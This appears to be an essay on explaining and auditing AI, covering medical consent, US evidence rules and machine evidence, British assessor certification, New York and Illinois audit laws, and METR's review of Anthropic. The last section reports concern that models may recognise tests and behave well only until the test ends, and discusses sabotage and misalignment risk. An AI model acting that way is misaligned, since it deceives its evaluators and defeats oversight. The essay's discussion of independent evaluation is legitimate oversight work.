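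| **Explainability** | Why did it reach this result about me? | It flagged the mole mainly because of its irregular colour. |

Each level comes with a duty. Disclosure follows from the duty not to deceive patients. Doctors also have to tell patients about the general risks of using AI, and about the risks of the particular system being used for people like them. At the last level, a doctor must be ready to defend or challenge the software's result, as she would a colleague's opinion.

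Attributions and counterfactuals answer only the last question. The patient can't learn from them whose skin was in the training photographs, or how often the software misses a melanoma. The hospital can answer the other three questions from its own records and the developer's, even if nobody can explain an individual result.

### What a patient needs to know before she consents

Before treating a patient, a doctor normally needs her informed consent, meaning that she agrees after learning about the main risks, benefits and alternatives. How much she needs to know about the software depends on how much her choice relies on it. If a biopsy has confirmed that her mole is a melanoma, she can decide about surgery without knowing why the software flagged it. But if the software's prediction is the main reason to have another round of chemotherapy, she needs to know how good the prediction is to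 weigh the treatment.

Ethicists disagree about how to set the standard for explanation. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* reviews arguments about software that supports medical decisions. In seven of the papers it covers, the necessary level of explanation depends on the system's risks or reach, in six on what current medical practice achieves, and in five on the values of the individual patient or professional. Others set the same minimum for every case, with 15 papers requiring openness about risks and benefits and 14 requiring methods that explain a model's outputs afterwards.

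Openness about risks and benefits seems the better minimum, because it is what a patient needs in order to choose. But a review of ethicists' arguments can't establish what patients want. Some may want every detail and others only their doctor's opinion, so doctors have good reason to ask.

In Theunissen and Browning's story, for example, the cancer patient's doctors couldn't answer some of her questions. Only one of these, about the basis for her own prediction, required an explanation of her individual result. The others, such as which cancers the system was most reliable for, are at the level of interpretability, and the hospital could have answered them before using the system on a patient.

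Radiologists in the Swedish mammography trial could likewise have told a woman that the software had helped find more cancers without more false alarms, even if they didn't know why it rated her scan as high-risk. That information is useful if she is deciding whether to be screened. But if the radiologist sees nothing suspicious on the scan and wants her to come back only because of the software's rating, she may reasonably want to know why it gave that rating.

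### Whether doctors can tell her

To explain how often software is right, a doctor has to do some translation. Suppose it detects 80% of melanomas and correctly clears 80% of harmless moles, and that 20 of every 1,000 moles in her clinic are melanomas. The software will flag 16 of the 20 melanomas, but also 196 of the 980 harmless moles. A flagged mole therefore has a chance of being a melanoma of

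$$\frac{16}{16+196}\approx 7.5\%$$

A patient who hears only that the software is "80% accurate" may think she almost certainly has cancer. It would be much better to tell her that about one in 13 flagged moles turns out to be a melanoma, which is reason enough to examine hers more closely. If the software clears a mole, the chance of a melanoma is about 1 in 200, because four of the 788 moles it clears are melanomas.

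The dermatologist also needs to know which accuracy figure applies to her clinic. The melanoma software of Chanda and colleagues scored 86.5% on test images from the same sources as its training data, but 76.9% on images from a clinic that had supplied no training data. These scores average its accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles. A doctor who has seen only the higher figure will unintentionally mislead her patients about the software's accuracy.

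Doctors are less well equipped to explain why software reached a particular result. Jin and colleagues asked the neurosurgeons to rate from 0 to 10 how closely each heatmap matched their own judgement, and ratings of the same heatmap differed widely. Two patients with similar scans could therefore hear different accounts of what the software had found. Doctors may also not realise that they have misunderstood an explanation. In a study of 27 ophthalmologists that Ud Din and colleagues describe, what the doctors understood often differed from what they thought they understood. Step-by-step reasoning from a language model is easier to repeat to a patient, but it may leave out what influenced the model.

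None of the clinician experiments above asked doctors to explain a result to a patient, so they give only indirect evidence of how well doctors would do it. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* sets out the argument that an explanation for people with a background in computer science will give a doctor little insight, while one simple enough for patients will be of little use to the doctor. If that is right, a doctor can't simply pass on the explanation she used to judge the result and needs a different one for the patient.

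*Re-focusing explainability in medicine* (Arbelaez Ossa, Starke and colleagues, 2022) proposes defining minimum standards of explanation that serve the needs of the different groups in healthcare. For patients, a hospital could meet much of such a standard with a short leaflet, like the one that comes with a drug, describing what the software is for, whom the developers tested it on and what kinds of errors it makes in that hospital. The doctor could then spend the consultation on what a leaflet can't cover, such as whether she agrees with the software's diagnosis of this patient. If she doesn't, she should tell the patient and explain what she saw that led her to disagree.

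Patients also need to know who is responsible for the diagnosis. Hanne expected to answer for her diagnoses, which is partly why she wanted to compare the model's predictions with what she saw. Adams links responsibility for a tool to understanding it, on the principle that "ought" implies "can". By the same principle, a doctor who ignores an obvious conflict between the software and the scan should answer for the mistake. But if the software was wrong in a way that no doctor could have noticed, more of the responsibility should fall on the hospital that chose it and the company that tested it. The doctor can still tell the patient what happened once those organisations have told her.

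## Expert witnesses and machine evidence in American courts

A patient rarely has anyone to check what her doctor tells her about diagnostic software. In an American trial, by contrast, a judge can refuse to hear an expert who explains technical evidence. If the judge allows the testimony, the other side's lawyer questions the expert under oath, often with help from a second expert whose job is to find the first one's mistakes.

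### Screening by a judge

Ordinary witnesses mostly testify about what they saw or heard. Expert witnesses may give opinions based on specialised knowledge, but in federal courts the side that calls one first has to satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The expert must be qualified by knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The side calling her must also show that, more likely than not:

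- (a) her knowledge will help the judge or jury
- (b) her testimony is based on sufficient facts or data
- (c) it is the product of reliable principles and methods
- (d) her opinion reflects a reliable application of them to the facts of the case.

Judges apply this rule in light of *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court case about whether the morning-sickness drug Bendectin had caused birth defects. The families who sued had eight experts with impressive credentials. The Supreme Court told judges to examine experts' methods as well as their credentials. It suggested asking whether a method can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong, and whether the field generally accepts it. When the case returned to the appeal court, the families lost, partly because none of their experts had published their work on Bendectin in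 a scientific journal.

A certificate in AI would therefore help an expert meet the first requirement, that she be qualified, but not the other four. If she had tested a credit model only on salaried borrowers, a judge could exclude her opinion about a self-employed borrower.

Screening by judges protects people only if judges are willing to turn experts away, and judges are usually lay people themselves. Chief Justice William Rehnquist worried in *Daubert* that the decision would require them to become "amateur scientists". Many judges avoided the problem by letting juries decide whether a method was reliable. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, this was why Rule 702 was amended in 2023 to spell out the standard of proof. The US National Research Council had found in 2009 that judges in criminal cases did not routinely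 hold forensic evidence to the *Daubert* standard.

### Questions from the other side

If the judge admits an expert's testimony, the opposing lawyer can cross-examine the expert. Suppose the refused loan applicant sues the bank, and the bank's expert testifies that her debts explain her low score. Her lawyer asks whom the expert compared her with, and gets the expert to admit that another comparison would make her income the reason instead. The lawyer can also ask who chose the comparison, how much the bank is paying the expert, and whether the expert has ever found fault with one of the bank's models.

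Cross-examination tests what an expert did in the case at hand, whereas a certificate records only that an examiner was once satisfied with her general competence. It also gives jurors much of the evidence that Goldman thought lay people could use to choose between experts, such as their interests, their track records and how they answer objections. And an expert who knows that an opponent will go through her work has a good reason to look for its faults first.

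But the lawyer has to know what to ask. Someone who hadn't consulted an expert would probably not think to ask about comparison groups, and many people can't afford an expert. Each side also picks experts who support its case, so their disagreement in court may make a settled question look open. The court appointed the expert in CK's case in Vienna, so that expert had less reason to take sides.

### Machine output without an expert

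Rule 702 applies to expert witnesses, but a party might try to present a machine's conclusion without calling one. The committee's example is a facial recognition match offered by someone who merely "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works. Rule 902(13) lets a party authenticate computer output with a written certification instead of a live witness, but the committee points out that authentic output can still be unreliable.

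Suppose the software wrongly matches one face in 10,000, and the police search a database of a million people. It will flag about 100 people who have nothing to do with the crime. A juror who hears only the error rate may think that a match almost proves guilt. An expert could correct this mistake, but the person who ran the search may not know the size of the database.

The committee responded with a draft Rule 707. The published text, set out in *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026), covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert witness but that would be subject to Rule 702 if a witness testified to it. A court could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's requirements (a) to (d). The draft exempted "the output of simple scientific instruments". According to UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, the committee voted eight to one in 2025 to publish the draft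 for comment, without any presumption that it should become law.

### Fifty-nine comments

The committee received 59 written comments by the deadline of 16 February 2026. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with revisions and 27 opposed it.

Supporters thought the rule would close a gap. Nicole Owens, the federal public defender for Idaho, told the committee that defenders were already seeing AI evidence presented without experts. Her example was Cellebrite, a tool that extracts the contents of phones. A plain copy of a phone may need no expert, but if someone feeds the contents into an AI tool that identifies patterns or infers relationships, the result is an opinion. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, added that a judge could currently admit such a conclusion through a lay witness without applying Rule 702.

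Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* quotes the Department of Justice's view that Rule 707 "would serve little purpose" because existing rules already cover AI evidence. Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association agreed. According to testimony prepared for the committee's hearing on 15 January 2026, a party would be unlikely to present AI evidence through a lay witness because doing so would be very risky.

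That is probably true when the other side has a good lawyer. But cross-examining someone who only pressed a button can show only that he doesn't understand the software, not that the software is wrong. A juror might reasonably decide that his ignorance is beside the point and accept the machine's result. The risk is greatest for a defendant who can't pay for his own expert.

Many comments, including some from supporters, complained that the rule's scope was unclear. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) noted that the term "machine-generated evidence", taken literally, includes a computer printout. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, warned that the term would cover location data, surveillance footage and electronic health records. The exemption for simple instruments didn't help much, because nobody could say which instruments counted as simple.

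A more serious objection was that the rule might encourage parties to offer a machine's opinion without an expert, the practice it was meant to control. The Washington Legal Foundation predicted that the rule would bring more unreliable evidence into trials. Setting conditions for admitting such opinions also shows parties how to get them admitted. Parties have a reason to try, because an expert is expensive and may make damaging admissions under questioning, while a printout can't be questioned. To prevent this, Lawyers for Civil Justice's *LCJ Public Comment on proposed new FRE 707* asked for expert testimony to be the default.

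### A redraft for models nobody can explain

The committee considered three new versions. The first always required an expert to establish that the evidence was reliable enough to admit. The second "ordinarily" required one, but let a judge accept other proof in exceptional circumstances, such as convincing validation tests. The third also required an expert at trial. Members preferred the second. It covered "artificial intelligence" instead of anything "machine-generated", dropped the exemption for simple instruments and required a party to notify its opponent before using such evidence.

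Under the draft's explanatory note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the party has not shown that its method is reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert describe how the system was trained and show, for example through validation studies, that it rarely makes errors. The committee thus treats explanation as the normal way to establish reliability and good test results as a possible substitute, which is a compromise between Cheon's position and London's.

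The note also lists what a judge should usually consider:

- whether the training data represent the population involved in the case
- whether anyone has tested the system in similar circumstances
- whether its output can be reproduced or audited
- whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it
- whether the opponent has access to it and enough information about how and why it works.

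This demanding list would give an opposing expert much of what she needs. But under the version the committee preferred, the expert who vouches for a system might speak only to the judge before the trial. The jury could then see the output with nobody to question about it. The committee acknowledged the concern and suggested that judges tell jurors that machine evidence can be wrong. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* asks whether such evidence can be meaningfully tested at trial without an expert to cross-examine. A general warning seems a poor replacement for questions about a specific result. The third version would have solved this problem by requiring an expert in every case, but that would have left Rule 707 with little to add to Rule 702.

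### Back for more study

On 7 May 2026 the committee unanimously decided to keep studying the redraft instead of publishing it. When its parent committee met on 3 and 4 June, Rule 707 was on the agenda only for information. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that it would be more than three years before any version could take effect.

The committee planned to discuss Rule 707 and a draft rule on deepfakes with AI specialists and trial lawyers at a conference during its meeting on 15 October 2026. The project seems to be fading. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes concerns about the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and how to define AI, and reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the effort. Mothballing would not be a formal rejection. The committee had already talked of keeping its deepfake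 rule in reserve until courts need it, and it could do the same with Rule 707.

No evidence rule yet squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant committed the crime, an example that *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces from the law professor Jeffrey Bellin.

### A sentence and a secret score

Two earlier state cases show how much depends on what an expert is allowed to examine. In 2013 the police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, the secret risk tool, which rated him high risk on all three of its measures. The judge mentioned the scores when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and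 five years of supervision.

Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the accuracy of a score whose calculation was secret. His expert testified at a later hearing that COMPAS was not designed for decisions about prison and that courts knew very little about how it compared a defendant with other people. But the expert couldn't say whether Loomis's score was wrong, because he couldn't see how the company had weighted the answers.

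In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could check the information about himself that went into the score and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. The court also ruled that judges must not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It required written warnings to accompany the scores, including that the method is a trade secret, that the scores are based on groups of offenders, and that some studies have questioned whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high-risk.

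Letting defendants check the inputs is valuable, since someone else's old conviction could be entered by mistake and raise the score. But a defendant could find every input correct and still have a score that is too high because of a programming error. A judge learns from the warnings that she can't see the method, which is useful, but they don't help her decide how far to discount the score. The rules of evidence mostly don't apply at sentencing, so nobody had to defend COMPAS against the *Daubert* questions before the judge read the scores. A revived Rule 707 would probably not change this, because it covers evidence at trial.

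### Reading the source code

Corey Pickett's lawyers got further. Prosecutors in New Jersey charged him with murder after a 2017 shooting in Jersey City, and relied on DNA from a gun and a ski mask. The samples contained DNA from several people, so prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, whose TrueAllele software estimates how strongly such a mixture points to a particular person. The company's co-founder, Mark Perlin, was the prosecution's expert.

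The defence asked to see the source code so that its experts could look for mistakes. Cybergenetics offered access on strict terms, including a $1 million penalty for a leak. Perlin also argued that code review was unnecessary because validation studies had shown that the program worked. The program had about 170,000 lines of code, which would take a person eight and a half years to read at ten lines an hour.

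The trial judge refused the request, but an appeal court reversed that decision in *State v. Pickett* (2021). It ordered the prosecution to give the defence the code and related documents under a protective order that would keep the trade secret from competitors. The court pointed to faults in other DNA programs, including one used by New York City's laboratory. A defence expert who was allowed to read that program's code had found a function, not disclosed by the laboratory, that dropped some data from the calculation.

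That example is a strong reply to the claim that validation makes inspection unnecessary. A program can do well on average in tests and still mishandle an unusual sample, and the defendant's sample may be unusual. The reply is weaker for a trained model. People wrote TrueAllele's instructions, so another programmer can compare them with the intended method. The code that runs a neural network may contain no mistakes and still not show why the network produced a given output. An expert who examines such a model needs permission to run it on samples of her choice more than she needs to read its code.

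*Pickett* is also only one state's decision, and appeals courts in Pennsylvania and California had earlier denied requests for the same company's code. Whether a defendant's expert can do more than Loomis's expert did may therefore depend on where the trial is.

### When the expert repeats the machine

In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York dispute over a family trust, an expert used Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to check his calculation of the losses. On the witness stand, he couldn't remember what he had asked it, identify the sources it used or explain how it worked. The judge put a similar question to Copilot on three court computers and got three answers: $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little over $951,000.

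The answers differed by less than 0.3%, so Copilot may have been roughly right. But the expert had no way of knowing whether it was, so he added only his own authority to its answer. The judge also found nothing to show that AI-generated evidence was generally accepted in the field, which is the test New York courts apply. A discussion in the agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) notes that a Washington State court reached the same conclusion in *State v. Puloka*. Such cases keep occurring. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes a multimillion-dollar lawsuit in which an expert used ChatGPT to help create his report.

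Courts already have a stricter rule for experts who repeat other people's statements. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), a forensic expert told the jury about a positive drug test using the report of another analyst, who did not testify. The Supreme Court held that a defendant has the right to confront the person whose statements are used against him this way, so another expert can't testify in that person's place. Most lower courts that have considered the question now think the expert may not even rely on such a report.

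A defendant can't confront software as they could a person. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules thinks the hearsay rule, which limits the use of statements made outside court, probably doesn't apply to AI output, because the rule's remedy is cross-examination, which software can't undergo. A defendant may therefore have more protection against an absent analyst than against a program that does the analyst's job. Bellin nonetheless looks to the hearsay rule for a solution.

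Until courts or lawmakers settle this, requirement (d) is the main protection. An expert who can't explain how a program applied its method to the case will struggle to show that it did so reliably. To meet the requirement, she should have tested the program herself and compared its answer with other evidence. Even an honest expert may believe she has done this when she has mostly deferred to the software, as the neurosurgeons tended to do once they had seen its answer. The opposing lawyer can check for this by asking what she concluded before she saw the output.

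## Britain's plan to certify AI assessors

A bank that wants someone to check its credit model may struggle to tell a good assessor from a bad one, because it has no equivalent of the American judge who can examine an expert's methods before a jury hears the testimony. The British government hopes to solve this problem by creating a recognised profession of AI assessors. Its plan is the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). If the plan works, Britain will have the certified experts whose existence González assumes.

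DSIT defines AI assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems. The term covers very different kinds of work. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, distinguish technical audits, which test a system's inputs and outputs for accuracy or bias, from compliance audits, which may check only whether a team has completed certain procedures. A technical audit might reveal that the bank's model wrongly refuses more women than men, whereas a compliance audit might establish that the bank had filed every form its policy required without revealing anything about the model.

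The plan also has an economic purpose. DSIT estimates that assurance contributed £1.01 billion to the British economy in 2024 and could contribute over £18.8 billion by 2035. It also expects assurance to make businesses more willing to adopt AI. That expectation is reasonable if assessors are as willing to fail bad systems as to pass good ones. But if the market grows by reassuring buyers, assessors who rarely find fault could also profit.

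### People, processes or firms

Suppose the bank hires a firm to test its model for bias. An institution could certify the person who runs the test, certify the testing procedure, or accredit the firm. DSIT considered all three and decided to start by certifying people. Its plan does not cover certifying AI products.

Certifying a procedure means checking it against a technical standard. Standards for bias tests and risk assessments exist, but many are new and few companies have adopted them. Certification can also be slow and expensive. DSIT cites a 2021 survey about an international cybersecurity certification scheme, where approval took six months to a year on average and many firms opted out because of the cost. Assessors also often combine several procedures to suit one client. Once a procedure is certified, it is hard to change when better methods appear.

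Accreditation has similar problems. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) checks whether organisations are competent to certify, test or inspect things. It is piloting accreditation for bodies that certify companies' AI management systems. But DSIT thought general requirements for assurance firms would be difficult to write because their work varies so much.

Certifying people seemed more practical. Professional bodies were already asking for it, and DSIT could point to the UK Cyber Security Council, which has a standard for judging the competence of cybersecurity workers. DSIT suggests certification could begin with auditors, because auditing is more mature than most other kinds of assurance.

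DSIT worried that certifying procedures would imply a consensus about best practice that doesn't exist. But certifying auditors requires much the same consensus, because an examiner has to decide whether an auditor tests models properly. This weakens the case for starting with people, though people do have one advantage over procedures, since a good auditor can change her methods when she learns of better ones. DSIT accepts that it may be too early for a regulated professional body and wants to settle ethics and skills first.

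### What the government found

The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, already offers a certificate in AI governance, and BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, offers one in building AI ethically. DSIT found it hard to establish how good the existing certificates are, and UKAS has not accredited any of the organisations that issue them. So a bank that sees one on an assessor's CV has little evidence that anyone competent has checked the organisation that issued it.

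There is also no agreed set of skills for AI auditors. Research by DSIT and the Alan Turing Institute concluded that auditors must be able to judge an AI system's effects on society as well as its technical compliance, and that they need to know about risks, regulation, ethics and the sector in question. Firms mostly train their own auditors because little outside training is practical enough, and relevant training is expensive.

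ICAEW's *Where will AI assurance skills come from?* (2025) reports how Cari Miller, who founded an American centre for AI governance, taught herself. "There's no university course for this," she told a conference of accountants. She studied published standards, listened to individual experts, followed makers of governance software on LinkedIn and went to their product demonstrations. This is a sensible way to keep up with a new field, but the products may be faulty. DSIT cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

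Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 people with experience of assurance, evaluation, standards or training. The interviewees agreed that assessors need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each they need, how to apply it and who should certify them. Groves and colleagues recommend modular certificates, since someone who assesses financial systems needs different knowledge from someone who assesses social media. That is better than a general credential in AI, because an assessor could take a module in lending before she examined the bank's model. They also warn that certification is "not a silver bullet" and might fail to make assessors' practices consistent.

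Miller expects assurance to be a "team sport" involving data scientists, lawyers, ethicists and specialists in each industry. If she is right, certificates for individuals can't show that a team has all the skills it needs. The bank would also want to know how the firm puts its teams together, which is closer to what accreditation examines.

The hardest obstacle is access to information, which has little to do with assessors' skills. To examine the bank's model properly, an assessor may need the training data, the model's outputs, the algorithm and its parameters, records of how the bank monitors and updates it, and documents about who manages it. Assurance firms told DSIT that they often struggle to get such information. Some clients worry about commercial secrets, some put other business first, and some don't realise how risky their systems are.

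DSIT suggests transparency standards, guidelines on what to share, and secure computing environments where assessors can test a system without exposing the company's private data. Guidelines would help a bank that is willing to cooperate but unsure what an assessor needs, though they would do little to get information from a bank with something to hide.

Even the UK government's AI Security Institute, which examines advanced models before their release, has no legal power to make companies share them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, recount that in September 2026 the White House reportedly asked AI companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to help set requirements for firms that assess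 AI in critical infrastructure, and UKAS to certify the firms that meet them. That would revive the route DSIT had put off, but it wouldn't give those firms any right of access.

### The consortium's first year

In June 2026 DSIT convened the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, led by BCS, for an initial year. The other founding members are UKAS, the national standards and measurement bodies, the Chartered Quality Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute and two independent experts. The trade association techUK leads an advisory group for industry. None of the founding members is a consumer organisation, though the Ada Lovelace Institute, where Groves works, researches AI and the public interest.

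The consortium's plans for the year, as BCS describes them, include:

- a voluntary code of ethics covering behaviour, independence and accountability, probably with a register of people who follow it
- a framework of the skills that assessors need
- a map of the information they need for different kinds of assessment.

It will also make recommendations on data standards and on how to build the profession, including whether to certify assessors or only register them. Registration would mean checking someone's existing skills and experience against a professional standard, whereas certification would usually involve training and examinations.

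None of the three main products seems to have appeared by December 2026. techUK's *One year on* (2026), written for a conference in September, described work on all of them as "underway". On 30 November, Buckley (2026) wrote in *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* that the consortium was "driving work on the profession", but mentioned nothing it had finished. The consortium isn't late, since its year runs until June 2027. But the three products are only components of a certification scheme, so a bank choosing an assessor today has much the same evidence as it had before the roadmap.

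Another limit of a voluntary code is that careless assessors need not sign it. It could still work if clients insisted on registered assessors and the body running the register removed those who broke the code. Both would have to happen, because clients have little reason to value a register if assessors who break the code stay on it.

### Public support for a register

BCS has evidence that the public supports registration. In a YouGov survey of over 2,000 British adults, 85% agreed that IT professionals whose systems affect the public should have to be on a public register and follow an independent code of conduct, as doctors and lawyers do. The Engineering Council's *AI professionals should be professionally registered reveals new BCS report* (2025) adds that 82% wanted registration and independent standards for people in high-impact AI roles, and 75% said they would trust an IT professional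 more if they were on such a register.

BCS, a professional body that registers IT workers, stands to gain members and influence if registration becomes compulsory. That is a reason to look at what the figures measure, though it doesn't make them wrong. The 85% were thinking about IT professionals in general, most of whom build or run systems rather than assess them. It is also easy to agree that people with important jobs should meet standards when nobody mentions the cost. Only half of the respondents said an independent body such as BCS should be responsible for the standards.

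The survey also supports a stronger measure than the government is planning, since respondents wanted registration to be required and the consortium's code will be voluntary. The 75% figure measures trust rather than trustworthiness. People would apparently trust a registered professional more even if the register did nothing to improve anyone's work, so whoever runs it has a duty to make sure it does.

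### Hiring tools in New York City

Britain's plan doesn't require anyone to have an AI system assessed, whereas New York City requires it of employers that use automated tools in hiring and promotion. Under Local Law 144, they must obtain an independent bias audit every year, post it publicly and tell candidates about the tool, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. A bias audit compares results between groups. If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, for example, women pass three quarters as often as men.

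The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement of the law up to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that he found enforcement "ineffective", partly because the city handled complaints badly and reviewed companies inaccurately. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, while the city's agency had found one.

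According to a press release from the Comptroller that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reproduced, the agency had most trouble catching employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Job applicants often didn't know that AI had screened them, so they couldn't complain.

These findings cover whether employers obeyed the law, but not the quality of the published audits. An auditor could correctly compare the pass rates of men and women but use records that omit many applicants. Better-qualified auditors might prevent that mistake, but they can't help if an employer never hires an auditor.

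### The largest AI developers in Illinois

Illinois adopted a law in July 2026 that will require yearly audits of a few very large companies from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies this duty to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models require the most computation. The act addresses catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, rather than decisions about individuals.

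The Act deals with several problems that DSIT left to guidelines and voluntary codes. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must get all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. To protect its secrets, the developer can require auditors to read the materials on its premises and restrict their note-taking.

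The auditor must also have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or hiring people with technical expertise in the safety of such models. The Act doesn't mention a certificate. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that the field has about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

The auditor checks compliance with the Act's rules, which largely leave each developer to write its own safety framework. A company could therefore pass by following an undemanding framework. But the rules also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An ambitious auditor could take that as a reason to test whether the company's safety claims are true, much as the evaluation group METR has done for Anthropic.

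### Who pays, and who can read the report

| | Britain's plan | New York City | Illinois, from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must have an audit** | Nobody | Employers that use automated hiring tools | The largest AI developers |
| **Who hires the assessor** | The client | The employer | The developer |
| **What the public can read** | Whatever the client publishes | The bias audit | A summary and a redacted report |

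In all three systems, the assessor usually works for the organisation whose AI she is assessing. DSIT calls the companies that give assessors information the assessors' "customers". Groves and colleagues use the term "third party" only for reviewers who have no contract with the organisation under review. They call those who do "second parties", though they accept that the line isn't always clear. By that definition, the independent auditor in Illinois is a second party, and so is a British firm that a bank hires to examine the bank's model.

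The Illinois rules on payment prevent the crudest form of influence, but a developer can still choose a more lenient auditor the following year, and an auditor who hopes to keep the contract will know this.

Someone else could pay. Buckley points out that most organisations running critical infrastructure buy AI rather than build it, so they could demand evidence of assurance before signing a contract. Miller thinks insurers may refuse to cover certain risks unless a company takes particular precautions. Buyers and insurers lose money when a system fails, so they have reason to want its faults found. But their interests differ from the refused loan applicant's. A bank that buys a credit model mainly wants to know whether it predicts defaults, and may care much less about the reliable borrowers it turns away. Governments could appoint the auditors instead, as Groves and colleagues note they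 do in some other fields.

Even in Illinois, the report goes first to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, who under the Act can access the report only "with redactions". According to MultiState, only the attorney general can enforce the law, and private citizens cannot sue. If a developer blacked out the description of a serious fault, the attorney general might never read it. The developer must describe and justify its redactions where it can do so without revealing what they protect.

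The Illinois report will still contain much more than a verdict. The auditor must describe any important departures from the rules and the reasons for them, set out her methods and the information she reviewed, and name the people who took part. Another specialist could learn a lot from it. Job applicants learn less from New York's audits. A woman who reads that a tool passes women three quarters as often as men has reason to be suspicious, but she still doesn't know why it rejected her.

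The refused loan applicant might get even less from Britain's plan. The bank could tell her that a registered assessor had approved its model, but she would not learn that it had counted a loan she had already repaid. The consortium has yet to finish its code of ethics, so it could still require assessors to publish a short, plain-language account of what they tested, what the client withheld and what faults they found. If an assessor had reported that the model often misjudged self-employed people, a self-employed applicant would have a good reason to ask the bank to reconsider her case.

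## Outside reviewers of Anthropic's AI systems

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already lets outsiders examine evidence it won't publish, more than a year before Illinois will require audits of the largest developers. Its main outside reviewer is Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that studies whether developers of the most advanced AI are on track to lose control of it. METR's staff test such models for a living, and few outsiders have seen as much of an AI company's internal evidence. They come close to the experts González had in mind, but even Anthropic's own researchers only partly understand the systems METR examines.

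### Terms of access

METR first reviewed one of Anthropic's risk assessments in October 2025. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) dealt with the risk that two Claude models might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic showed METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of its report.

A year later, on 15 October, Anthropic went further and announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". According to a Japanese news report by Akinai (2026), the team's six members get company hardware and office space and can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

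Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore wants evaluators to examine the information and give the public their evidence and conclusions. It also says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

METR is funded by donations and has not accepted money from AI companies. It also turns down donations from employees of the leading ones, but it does accept large numbers of free tokens, the units in which these companies sell use of their models. METR can probably risk offending the companies, since its *Updates* reports that METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

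METR's two main reviews that autumn had very different terms:

| | Review of 20 October | Assessment of 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| **What METR examined** | Anthropic's internal risk report | Internal data, plus interviews with about 15 employees |
| **What Anthropic could do before publication** | Veto the review or redact any part of it | Redact non-public information |
| **What Anthropic redacted** | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

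### Low risk, for now

The October review was about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, argued that known misalignment would probably do little harm and that severe undetected misalignment was unlikely. It also acknowledged that Anthropic's models might recognise tests more often than the company believed. That would be serious, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only until the test is over.

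Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, but only as a best guess. Their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. They relied much less on Anthropic's safeguards or the training meant to make its models behave well.

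A verdict that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited goes out of date as models improve, and it doesn't show how a more capable model would behave. METR reported two weeks later that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, so its reassurance may not last long.

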